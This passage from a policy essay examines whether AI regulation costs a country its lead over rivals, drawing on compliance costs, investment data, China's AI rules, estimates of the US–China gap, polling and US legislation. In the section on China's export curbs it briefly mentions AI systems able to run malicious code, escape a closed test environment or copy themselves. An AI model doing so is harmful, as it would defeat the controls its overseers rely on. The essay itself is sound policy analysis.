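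Large companies coped better than small ones. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg examined more than 27,000 websites and the outside companies that supplied them with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU, and the supplier market became 17% more concentrated on a standard index. By the end of 2018, websites were using about as many suppliers as before the law.

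This evidence shows that a rule can reduce business even if no company relocates, because investors back fewer new companies and some products never appear. None of it shows companies moving out of Europe. New companies bear much of the loss, which gives a government a good reason to exempt small developers or give them simpler duties. An exemption would be harder to justify for the few companies that train frontier models, since they are large and their risks are the reason for the rule.

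### The 590,000 hours

Supporters of the race argument also point to what large companies spend on compliance. In *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China*, published in May 2026, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, wrote that Meta had spent 590,000 engineering hours complying with the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law for the largest online platforms. ITIF equated this to 355 engineers working full time for a year and described them as "completing paperwork for a foreign regulator".

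The number comes from Meta's first compliance report under the law, in which the company counted more than 590,000 hours of "engineering and technical work" over two years (Meta, 2024). Engineers spent those hours changing Meta's products rather than doing paperwork. They built controls that let people keep their Facebook and Instagram data separate, an option to pay for a service without advertisements, and a way for other messaging services to connect to WhatsApp.

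ITIF's conversion to 355 engineers is reasonable if each works about 1,660 hours a year. But Meta gave a period of two years, so the total comes to about 178 engineers at a time, or about a quarter of one per cent of the roughly 67,000 people Meta employed at the end of 2023. Meta also said that over 11,000 employees had worked on compliance, so engineers' hours are only part of the cost.

ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Meta, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Anthropic and Nvidia among donors of more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. Meta named ITIF among its "authoritative third-party sources" in a submission on EU digital rules that appears in the German parliament's lobby register. The number may still be correct, but ITIF adds no independent evidence for it because it is repeating a donor's claim about a law the donor dislikes.

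According to Truth on the Market's *The Digital Markets Act as an EU Digital Tax* (2025), Google assigned about 3,000 people full time for two years to a single article of the DMA. That would be about 6,000 years of work, roughly 17 times Meta's engineering total for the whole law, so the two companies are probably counting different things. A Meta representative said its spending was "a long way north" of outside estimates of $10 million to $20 million a year.

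Estimates for the whole industry are harder to use. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, puts the cost of EU digital rules to American companies at up to $97.6 billion a year. *Guarding the Gates*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calculates that the DMA and the EU's law on online content could cost five American companies 8% to 13% of their EU revenue. That estimate depends on the assumption that the companies spend 1% of their worldwide revenue on compliance.

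There is still a good case that the rules are costly. Meta (2026) complains that it built compliance measures for Facebook Marketplace at substantial cost before the service was removed from the DMA's scope. That work was largely wasted, and a smaller company might not have been able to afford it. ITIF is also right that engineers who redesign a product for one regulator cannot spend those hours on other work. It is also right that the DMA covers five American companies but only one Chinese one.

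But the DMA is not an AI law, and it gives Meta no reason to leave California because it applies wherever Meta's engineers work. The figures are evidence about lost business but only weak evidence about AI, because they do not show how many of those engineers would otherwise have built frontier models.

### How much of the evidence for cheap rules concerns AI?

Unlike ITIF, Abiri argues that well-designed rules do little to slow companies down, because companies can plan for clear requirements. He draws on a wide range of evidence, but little of it comes from AI regulation.

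| Evidence | Field | Does it test an AI law? |
|---|---|---|
| The UK financial regulator's "sandbox", where companies try out products under supervision | Finance | No |
| Innovation after environmental rules | Manufacturing and energy | No |
| Faster approval of new drugs in the United States | Medicine | No |
| A survey of institutional investors | Digital assets | No |
| Faster data clearance at IBM | AI | No, IBM adopted industry standards |
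| A game-theory study of regulation in five jurisdictions | AI | No, it is a theoretical model |
| Approval of Chinese language models | AI | Yes |

The sandbox offers some of the best evidence. Companies in it raised 15% more funding and were 50% more likely to raise capital. Abiri also reports that companies that completed their tests received 6.6 times as much investment as others. That comparison probably overstates the sandbox's effect, because the regulator chooses which companies may enter and stronger companies are more likely to finish.

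The median time to review a new drug in the United States fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 months after Congress changed the system, in part by letting the regulator collect fees from drug companies and hire more reviewers. This suggests that a well-funded regulator can be strict without being slow. An AI licensing agency with the same powers but too few experts might be slow to approve new systems.

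Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Abiri credits Cohen and Tubb with a meta-analysis of 58 studies which, he writes, found that environmental rules consistently encourage innovation, but their meta-analysis covered 103 publications. The number 58 matches *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which studied green innovation, so he may have confused the two. He also presents the investor survey as early evidence from "AI-specific regulation", but the 57% of institutional investors who identified clear rules as the main driver of growth were referring to digital assets, a market that includes cryptocurrencies.

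Abiri's only evidence about a binding AI law comes from China, where most leading models passed a government check within weeks but Baidu's chatbot waited about six months. He also concedes that badly designed rules can be expensive. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act raised costs for American banks by more than $50 billion a year, and some small banks stopped offering mortgages.

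His evidence is enough to reject the claim that all regulation cripples an industry, but it does not show that a licence for frontier models, or a limit on how fast they may improve, would burden developers only slightly. Those rules are meant to slow some developers down, so the better defence is that the extra safety is worth the delay.

### Where AI companies and their money have gone

Private investment in AI is concentrated in the United States. Stanford University's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* put the 2024 total at $109 billion there, compared with $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in the United Kingdom. American institutions produced 40 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions 15 and European ones three.

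The timing does not fit well with the idea that Europe's rules caused the investment gap. The AI Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models began only in August 2025, after the gap had opened. Investors could have anticipated them, since the European Commission proposed the law in 2021, though its first draft did not single out such models. The British figure also counts against this explanation, because the United Kingdom had left the EU and had no general AI law, yet it attracted about one twenty-fourth as much private investment as the United States.

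Other differences offer a better explanation. Abiri cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's lag in technology mostly to small and divided capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets. A growing company in California can raise money from investors who have funded many similar companies, hire from nearby companies and sell to a large domestic market in one language. Repealing an AI law would not give companies in Paris or London any of these advantages.

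Founders give similar reasons. Abiri also cites a survey by Tech Nation, a British network for technology companies, in which 43% of UK founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. Tech Nation pointed to shortages of specialist talent and of capital for growing companies. The survey recorded intentions rather than actual moves, and the UK had no AI act that could have prompted founders to leave.

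Companies continued to invest in the EU after the new duties began. In September 2025 Mistral, a French developer of general-purpose models, raised €1.7 billion in a funding round led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. In November Microsoft announced a $10 billion investment in data-centre capacity in Portugal, and Anthropic announced offices in Paris and Munich. These examples rule out a general exodus of companies and investment from the EU, but they don't show how much more companies would have invested under lighter rules. An office that sells a model to European customers is also weak evidence of where the developer will train its next one.

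Companies have threatened to leave. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave, and by September OpenAI had announced an office in Dublin. His threat concerned sales to Europeans, which is different from moving a laboratory. Companies have since delayed some products in the EU.

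In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of frontier models, and warned that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so the warning was never tested. Such warnings are much easier to find than examples of frontier developers moving because of an AI law. This is limited evidence against the relocation claim, because few laws have yet placed expensive duties on training.

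Tracking where companies have their headquarters may also miss work that moves abroad, because a company can move a training run without moving its staff. OpenAI told the British government in 2025 that companies choose where to train models based partly on regulatory clarity and ease of compliance, along with the cost of infrastructure. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, a London company, over the use of its pictures. In 2025 Getty dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. The case did not show that Stability AI had trained its model abroad to avoid British copyright law, but it did show that a rule tied to the place of training can miss a developer based in the country.

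## Would a country that regulates AI fall behind China?

A rule can hold a country's AI developers back even if none of them moves abroad. People who make the race argument worry most about losing ground to China, and they rely on two premises. One is that Chinese developers work without comparable rules. The other is that the country that gets ahead will stay ahead, so even a short delay could do permanent damage.

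President Trump argued in November 2025 that China could gain ground by moving faster and imposing lighter barriers, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US* (2025). In September 2026, shortly before a summit with Xi Jinping, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also", as The Standard reported in *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). Xi said at the White House the same day that AI development should be "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’*.

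### What China requires of AI companies

China's rules are a better guide than either leader's remarks. In *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, Sheehan (2026) counts more than half a dozen binding national AI regulations in China. Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, considers them the most extensive and burdensome in the world over the past four years.

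Chinese regulators started in 2021 with recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which posts or videos a person sees. They then restricted deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos. At first, they mainly worried that AI might disrupt censorship.

The rule with the largest effect came in 2023, after the success of ChatGPT. It covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. Before offering a model to the public, a company must register it with the government, screen its training data for forbidden material, and ask it thousands of questions on sensitive topics, from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination. At least 90% of the model's answers must be "correct", meaning that they fit China's content rules.

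The first draft of China's rules was stricter. Abiri notes that the final version dropped a general licensing requirement and an output-accuracy clause that he calls unrealistic. It kept the requirements to undergo security assessments, file algorithms with the regulator and follow "core socialist values".

The government has since added rules that have less to do with censorship. Companies must label AI-generated content, and *2026 AI Regulations in China* (China Briefing, 2026) gives this requirement as one reason enforcement became tougher in 2026. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has penalised apps, including the video editor Jianying, over their labels.

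In April 2026, China's Cyberspace Administration and four other departments issued new rules on AI services that imitate a human personality, effective 15 July, according to People's Daily Online's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026). The rules cover services that offer "sustained emotional interaction", according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). Providers must remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use and intervene if a user is in severe distress.

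The same rules prohibit excessive flattery and emotional manipulation. They also stop companies from offering minors virtual relatives or partners, according to Infobae's *China endurece la regulación de servicios de IA que imitan personalidad* (2026). ByteDance and Alibaba closed the customised AI agents in their Doubao and Qwen apps before the rules took effect. Guo's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026) adds that the rules provide for security assessments and algorithm filing, tools that regulators also used in 2023.

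### Where China's rules stop

The 2023 rules apply only to products for the public, according to a Reuters report that Abiri cites. A company that trains a model for research, or lets only its own engineers use it, does not have to put it through the test first. The 2026 rules exclude tools for office work, education and scientific research unless they involve sustained emotional interaction. China therefore regulates chatbots heavily but gives developers much more freedom at the stage where they might use one AI to build the next.

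The test is also a poor check for catastrophic risks, because a model that gives approved answers about politics might still be able to break into a power company's network.

The Chinese government has begun to address such dangers, but mainly through export controls. In October 2026 two ministries proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies. According to Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the draft would ban companies from exporting AI systems that are especially good at running malicious code, escaping from a closed test environment or copying themselves. It would not stop a company from building such a system or using it in China.

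Chinese officials are also preparing safety standards that would cover AI from development to deployment, partly out of concern that it could escape human control. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) summarises press reports of the plan. The reports give no date for the standards, so nobody has to follow them yet.

None of these rules is public control as defined here, because Chinese citizens cannot vote out the people who write them. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, Wang (2026) argues that the debate is quiet because of "control, not consent". This gives democracies a good reason not to copy China's system, but Chinese companies still bear the cost of complying with it.

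### Did regulation slow China down?

Sheehan bases this argument on what happened after China's generative AI rules took effect in mid-2023. At the time, China's best models were far behind American ones and seemed likely to fall further back, but Chinese companies largely caught up while complying with the rules. In early 2025, the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, cut the value of American technology shares by hundreds of billions of dollars.

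The rules did make some companies wait months for approval, and led others to give up on generative AI and turn to industrial uses. We can't tell what those companies might have built by comparing the best Chinese and American models.

Sheehan thinks capital, researchers and computing power matter far more than policy, and he does not claim that regulation caused China to catch up. But he thinks China limited the damage from regulation by issuing narrow rules quickly, revising them often and leaving details to technical standards that companies helped to shape. Regulators had only a crude understanding of algorithms in 2022, but they became faster and more reasonable after years of meetings with companies.

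In a 2025 article that Abiri quotes, however, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang describes China's approach as strategically lenient and says it may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. The removal of the licensing requirement from the 2023 draft supports her view. The smoother enforcement that Sheehan praises may support it too, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a regulator has become more efficient or more lenient.

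Sheehan and Zhang can both be right, because China is strict about what a chatbot may tell the public and much more relaxed about how a company trains it. Trump's suggestion that China has lighter barriers is therefore wrong about public chatbots but partly right about training.

China's experience with compulsory testing is good evidence that a country can test models before release without losing its place in AI. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that invited companies to submit powerful models for government testing thirty days before release. He had cancelled an earlier version with a ninety-day period because he didn't want to "get in the way of" America's lead. Sheehan points out that both versions were far less burdensome than China's tests.

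The same evidence is much less useful for judging a limit on training. The SAFE draft in Congress would allow a US agency to restrict how fast models improve, and none of the Chinese rules that Sheehan describes does that. China was also catching up for most of this period, and a delay probably hurts a company less when it is following a proven method than when it is trying to discover a new one.

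### How long does a lead last?

Abiri calls the second premise the durable lead assumption. Trump put it briefly in September 2026, when he told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI wins", as quoted in Republic World's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*.

Supporters of this assumption give three reasons why a lead might last. Frontier models need data centres that cost billions of dollars, which few competitors can afford. Export controls can keep the best chips away from a rival. Customers may stay with the first product they adopt because switching is expensive.

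Abiri tests the assumption with figures from Stanford University's AI Index, which show how quickly the American lead shrank in 2024:

| Test | Earlier US lead | Later US lead |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers | 9.3% (January 2024) | 1.7% (February 2025) |
| MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 17.5 points (end of 2023) | 0.3 points (end of 2024) |
| MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 24.3 points (end of 2023) | 1.6 points (end of 2024) |

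These figures are out of date, and they may overstate how much the gap closed. When the best models approach full marks on a test, their scores converge even if one model is still much better at harder tasks.

Estimates in months are more useful because they indicate how long a country could exploit an advance before its rival matched it. In January 2026, the PolitiFact fact-check *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI* (Tuquero, 2026) rated that claim half true because experts measured the lead in months. It reported one estimate that Chinese companies would match the best new model in roughly six to 18 months. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said Chinese models were six months behind.

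Graylin, who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, gave a lower estimate in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* in spring 2026. He wrote that the gap had narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three, but did not explain how it was measured. He also noted that four of the six most-used models on the service OpenRouter that April were Chinese. But by his account, recent Chinese models cost about a tenth as much as leading American ones, so their popularity does not prove that they were equally capable.

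The gap has both widened and narrowed. Sheehan wrote in June that American companies had regained some of their advantage over the past year, and cited the cybersecurity abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. By October Chinese start-ups had made significant progress in closing the gap again, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), which mentioned Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Trump had said in late September that the United States was "leading China by a lot", as *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports. The estimates given in months are all under two years.

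The gap between countries is also a rough guide to the gap between closed and open-weight models, because the leading American models are mostly closed and most Chinese ones are open, though some, such as ByteDance's Doubao, are closed. Graylin adds that small models from Alibaba's open Qwen family can run on an iPhone and perform about as well as the best models from a year earlier. If he is right, phones could run models as capable as today's best in about a year.

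### How an advance spreads

Two American law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI development is not a race because it has no finish line, unlike the space race, which had one on the Moon. In their view, a country could win permanently only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research or threatening it into submission. They also argue that moving faster can help the rival, because every advance gives other developers something to copy.

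Some of this copying is done openly. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built smaller versions of its R1 model on Meta's open-weight model Llama, and Meta then reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek got its results. Graylin describes how the American company Cursor based a coding model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

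Developers can also learn from a model they cannot download by collecting many of its answers and training their own model on them, a method called distillation. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's accusation that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. Graylin doubts that copying explains most of China's progress, since researchers in China now publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers. He also says that most AI laboratories distil one another's models.

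Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Even if a contract forbids an engineer to take computer code to a new employer, the engineer can still remember which experiments failed. Abiri cites a finding that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had done their undergraduate studies in China. Spies and hackers can also obtain this knowledge, and a breach at OpenAI in 2023 exposed details of its internal AI work.

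Sometimes competitors only need to know that an idea works to reproduce it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that spends extra computing time on reasoning before it answers. The company revealed little about the method, but other developers learned from its success where to direct their efforts. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach.

Arbel and Tokson expect commercial leads to be fragile as well, because buyers often treat models as interchangeable and care about price, speed and reliability as well as ability. Recent releases are consistent with this. Xinhua's *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026), a review of AI news from November, reports that Alibaba's new Qwen4-Max cost about 60% less per task than its predecessor, while OpenAI cut the price of access to its latest model by 20%.

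### Could computing power or self-improvement preserve a lead?

Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that countries have kept leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips for decades. Those leads depend on factories, enormous investment and practical skills that people can't learn from a paper. If AI depends mainly on computing power, an American lead might last too. Abiri estimates that the US has about ten times as much computing capacity for AI as China.

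Arbel and Tokson reply that o1 shifted the competition towards better algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could innovate with fewer chips. That answers only part of the objection, because even if both countries had equally good models, the one with ten times the computing power could run far more experiments, serve more customers and put more AI agents to work.

But the claim that the American lead will last is a poor argument against regulation. If the United States is ahead because it has more chips and capital, a safety test will not take them away. Sheehan similarly says that these resources favour American companies whatever rules emerge. Only a rule that restricted computing power, or substantially slowed its use, would put this advantage at risk.

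The other reason to expect a lasting lead is recursive self-improvement, which might let the country that starts first pull further ahead. Arbel and Tokson doubt this because each improvement in AI usually takes more effort than the last. Chips and electricity would also limit how fast a system could improve itself, and China has an advantage in electricity. According to Graylin, the country adds more generating capacity each year than the rest of the world combined.

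Yet faster progress would make even a short lead matter more. Suppose AI capabilities double at the same rate in both countries and China stays six months behind. If doubling takes a year, the American system will be about 1.4 times as capable as the Chinese one. If it takes four months, the American system will be 2.8 times as capable, and if it takes two months, eight times. In the four-month case, a safety rule that delayed American developers by two months would reduce their advantage from 2.8 times to 2, assuming Chinese developers did not slow down as well. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show how the same delay could reduce the American advantage more as AI improves faster.

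Governments also take time to put more advanced models to use. Graylin notes that the US military can take more than a year to approve a model for its most sensitive work. He cites reports that planners of recent operations against Iran used a version of Claude that was 20 months old. If so, a military seeking to use a lead of a few months would gain more from faster approval than from weaker rules for developers.

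### Fast diffusion also weakens restraint

Fast copying weakens the case for dropping safety rules to get ahead, but it also means that a country achieves less by holding back a dangerous advance. Suppose the United States bans the release of a model that can attack computer networks. If a foreign developer publishes the weights of a similar model six months later, the ban has delayed the danger by six months.

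Criminals already use AI tools that anyone can obtain. In November 2026 hackers broke into a system belonging to the College Board, which runs a major US university entrance exam. Xinhua reports that early findings pointed to an open-source AI tool called ARTEX, which other hackers had used against American companies and government bodies since August. Licensing new models would not remove the copies of such tools that criminals already have.

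Even a short delay can be useful if defenders can use the time to prepare. A few months might be enough for software companies to fix weaknesses that a new model could exploit, or for hospitals to improve their backups. A delay that short would help much less against a danger that takes years to prepare for, such as a new biological weapon.

Stricter American rules might also slow China. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) describes an argument that they would, because China's progress depends closely on progress in the United States. DeepSeek's quick response to o1 supports this idea. But Chinese laboratories also make their own discoveries, and they need American ones less as the gap closes. With a gap of only two or three months, they could soon run out of American advances to copy and would have to make new ones themselves.

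People on both sides sometimes consider how quickly AI spreads to other countries only when it helps their case. Someone who expects an American lead to last for years cannot consistently dismiss American restraint by saying that China would have the same technology in a few months. Supporters of a national rule who think every lead disappears within months also cannot promise that the rule will keep a dangerous capability out of the world for long.

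But governments can influence how fast AI spreads, and China's proposed export controls would affect one of the main channels. Companies would need a licence to export the weights of some of the most advanced models, including those with at least two trillion parameters. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports could receive automatic licences. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) reports that companies already have to register exports while the government considers the draft, and calls openness China's "secret sauce" in AI. Colville considers the automatic licences the main uncertainty, because they could add only a little paperwork or give the government real power over what Chinese developers publish. If China used the licences to hold back its most capable models, American and European rules on release would become more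 effective.

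## Do elected governments turn public demand for AI rules into law?

Fear of rival countries can lead legislators to block an AI rule before any company moves abroad or any Chinese developer catches up, even if the fear turns out to be wrong.

### What voters want

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In an AP-NORC poll from September 2026, 64% of adults said so, while 8% said it was developing too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

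Demand for AI regulation crosses party lines, though it is stronger among Democrats. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 72% of voters already wanted to slow AI development in July 2023, based on a survey for a think tank that favours caution.

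People can tell a pollster that safety is important without giving anything up, so questions that make them choose are more useful. Gallup, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (2026), and the America's New Majority Project all report such questions.

| Poll | Who answered | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | US adults | Keep safety and data rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80% for rules, 9% for speed |
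| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% for care, 20% for speed |
| Change Research (Swartz), April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules even if China might take the lead | A majority for stricter rules |
| America's New Majority Project, 2024 or earlier | US voters | Limits on AI or the fastest possible development, before and after considering the threat of Chinese leadership | Support for speed rose from 19% to 33%; 50% still wanted limits |

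The wording of the question matters a good deal. Gallup did not mention China. Fox mentioned China only in the option for speed, so people could choose care without accepting that China might win. Change Research stated that risk, but Swartz's summary gives no percentages. The America's New Majority Project poll best measures how much the China argument changes minds, because it asked the same people the same question twice. The argument moved 14 people in every hundred towards speed, a substantial effect but not enough to produce a majority. That poll is at least two years old.

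Many Americans may find the argument weak because they don't think the United States is ahead. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 36% of the 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 said China was more advanced in AI, and 12% said the United States was. In the same survey, 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, including 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats.

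People also want things that may conflict. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September 2026 survey of 2,051 adults in which most wanted to slow AI development, but most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Both can happen only if China slows down too or is already moving much more slowly. A politician who votes against a safety law can therefore cite majority support for beating China, even though most people choose safety when pollsters make them choose between the two.

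Evidence from other countries is older. In an early 2023 study by the accounting firm KPMG, cited by Axios, 71% of people across 17 countries thought AI regulation was necessary. In a separate British survey, 62% wanted laws and regulations on the use of AI. But fewer than half of people in the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom were confident that their governments could regulate AI, compared with 70% in India and 86% in China, where people may feel less free to criticise the government.

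Voters clearly want legislators to act on AI, but have given them much less guidance about what to do. Americans also disagree on who should write the rules. In the Fox poll, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president.

### Congress and the states

The clearest test of the race argument in Congress was the Senate's vote on the ten-year ban on state AI laws. The House had passed the ban by a single vote in May 2025, as part of a huge tax and spending bill. Many representatives cared mainly about the rest of the bill, and the Republican Marjorie Taylor Greene later said she hadn't known the ban was in it. On 1 July the Senate voted on the ban separately and removed it, 99 to 1.

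Senators had heard the warnings about China but gave more weight to other concerns. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, feared that the ban would cancel state protections for children and musicians. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had also asked Congress to reject it.

Republican leaders tried again in December 2025 but failed to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill. Trump then signed an executive order in which he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so in March 2026 the White House (2026) proposed a national framework that asked Congress to override them. Congress has not enacted it. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026), the Democratic victory in November made a federal override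 much less likely, because most Democratic proposals would let states add stricter rules.

Meanwhile, states passed laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

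New York's RAISE Act places similar duties on large developers from January 2027, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois legislators have since passed their own frontier AI law, SB 315. National Law Review expects state laws to remain the main standard companies must meet in the United States.

These laws suggest that fear of losing companies doesn't always defeat regulation. State legislators should feel that fear more than members of Congress, because a developer can leave a state more easily than the country. But voters don't hold state legislators responsible for national security, so they can vote for a safety law and leave competition with China to the federal government.

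Fear of losing companies may still have weakened the laws. California adopted SB 53 only after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill. New York's legislature approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated them down to $1 million and $3 million. Neither state requires developers to get permission before training or releasing a model.

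### Ninety days, then thirty

The race argument visibly affected Trump's executive order of June 2026. The White House had planned to sign a similar order in late May and had invited technology executives to the ceremony. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the event after Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sacks lobbied against the order overnight. Sacks reportedly called it "just something doomers wanted". Trump publicly cited the American lead over China as his reason.

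According to Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026), technology companies wanted to cut the draft order's 90 days of testing to 14, and Trump settled on 30. Geo News also cites reports that Sacks called Trump to warn that the measure would hurt the United States in its race with China. White House staff had thought Sacks supported it.

This episode shows that the race argument can weaken a safety measure within days. It also shows how hard it is to separate that argument from lobbying. Trump may have believed the warning about China, but he heard it partly from Musk and Zuckerberg, who had a financial interest in the outcome because the government would have asked their companies to hand over their models.

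Testing would have been voluntary even under the longer version. Both texts said that they did not authorise compulsory licensing or approval, although some officials had earlier compared the plan to the agency that approves new medicines. Trump's concern about China therefore explains why the testing period shrank, but not why testing was voluntary.

Under the final order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to qualify, using classified tests of their ability to attack computers. The 30 days in the text refer to the period before a developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run essential services, although news reports described them as a period before public release. The government could therefore see a model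 some time before the public does.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how well this works. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocacy organisations asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework for these reviews. They praised the administration's efforts but objected to a confidential process.

The White House accord of 29 September went further on paper. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* lists the four layers of oversight its signatories promised: controls on each model, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members. However, Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or standard method of testing. The signatories accepted that turning their commitments into law might later make sense.

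### Money and the midterms

Technology investors, executives and companies spent heavily on both sides to influence who would write any such law. Leading the Future, a network of political groups that wants light regulation, spent at least $54 million on the midterms, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Its donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Public First, which supports stricter rules, spent more than $63 million. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that one of Public First's groups had raised by September.

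Both networks claimed victories, but their success rates are misleading. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress and at least 41 won, but many of them were in safe seats. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. In the most expensive direct contest between the networks, Leading the Future contributed $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Bores lost, although Public First spent $15 million supporting him.

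His defeat may have frightened other politicians at first, but it also mobilised the industry's opponents. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman withdrew a planned donation of $25 million. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election.

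The China argument does not seem to have helped Republicans with voters. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology companies, said that "'beat China' did not resonate at all" in places where the party needed it to (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*). In South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points, a Republican senator lost despite millions of dollars from groups linked to the AI industry.

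Not all of the result can be read as support for frontier safety laws. The NBC exit poll combined AI and data centres when it asked what had influenced people's votes. HR NEWS attributes much of the anger about data centres to electricity bills rather than fear of the technology. Voters also had a direct say over data centres, approving more than 40 local measures to restrict them, but they have no such say over how companies train models.

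### What the new Congress can pass

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have many AI proposals ready. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) and National Law Review describe several that would place binding duties on developers.

| Proposal | Who leads it | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte, Republican, with 11 co-sponsors from both parties | Independent audits and incident reports; the commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk |
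| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu, Democrat | Developers must be able to shut their systems down; the homeland security secretary could order a shutdown after certain disasters |
| CLAIM Act (draft) | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Developers would be liable if their AI did something that would be unlawful for a person |
| Senate framework | Maria Cantwell, Democrat | Enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and compulsory incident reports |

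Some bills go further and would ban superintelligence or pause advanced development. The parties also agree on some less drastic measures. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft on frontier AI by Obernolte and Trahan (2026), has the same date as Trump's June order. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, worked with Democrats on a bill against catastrophic risks, according to the Los Angeles Times.

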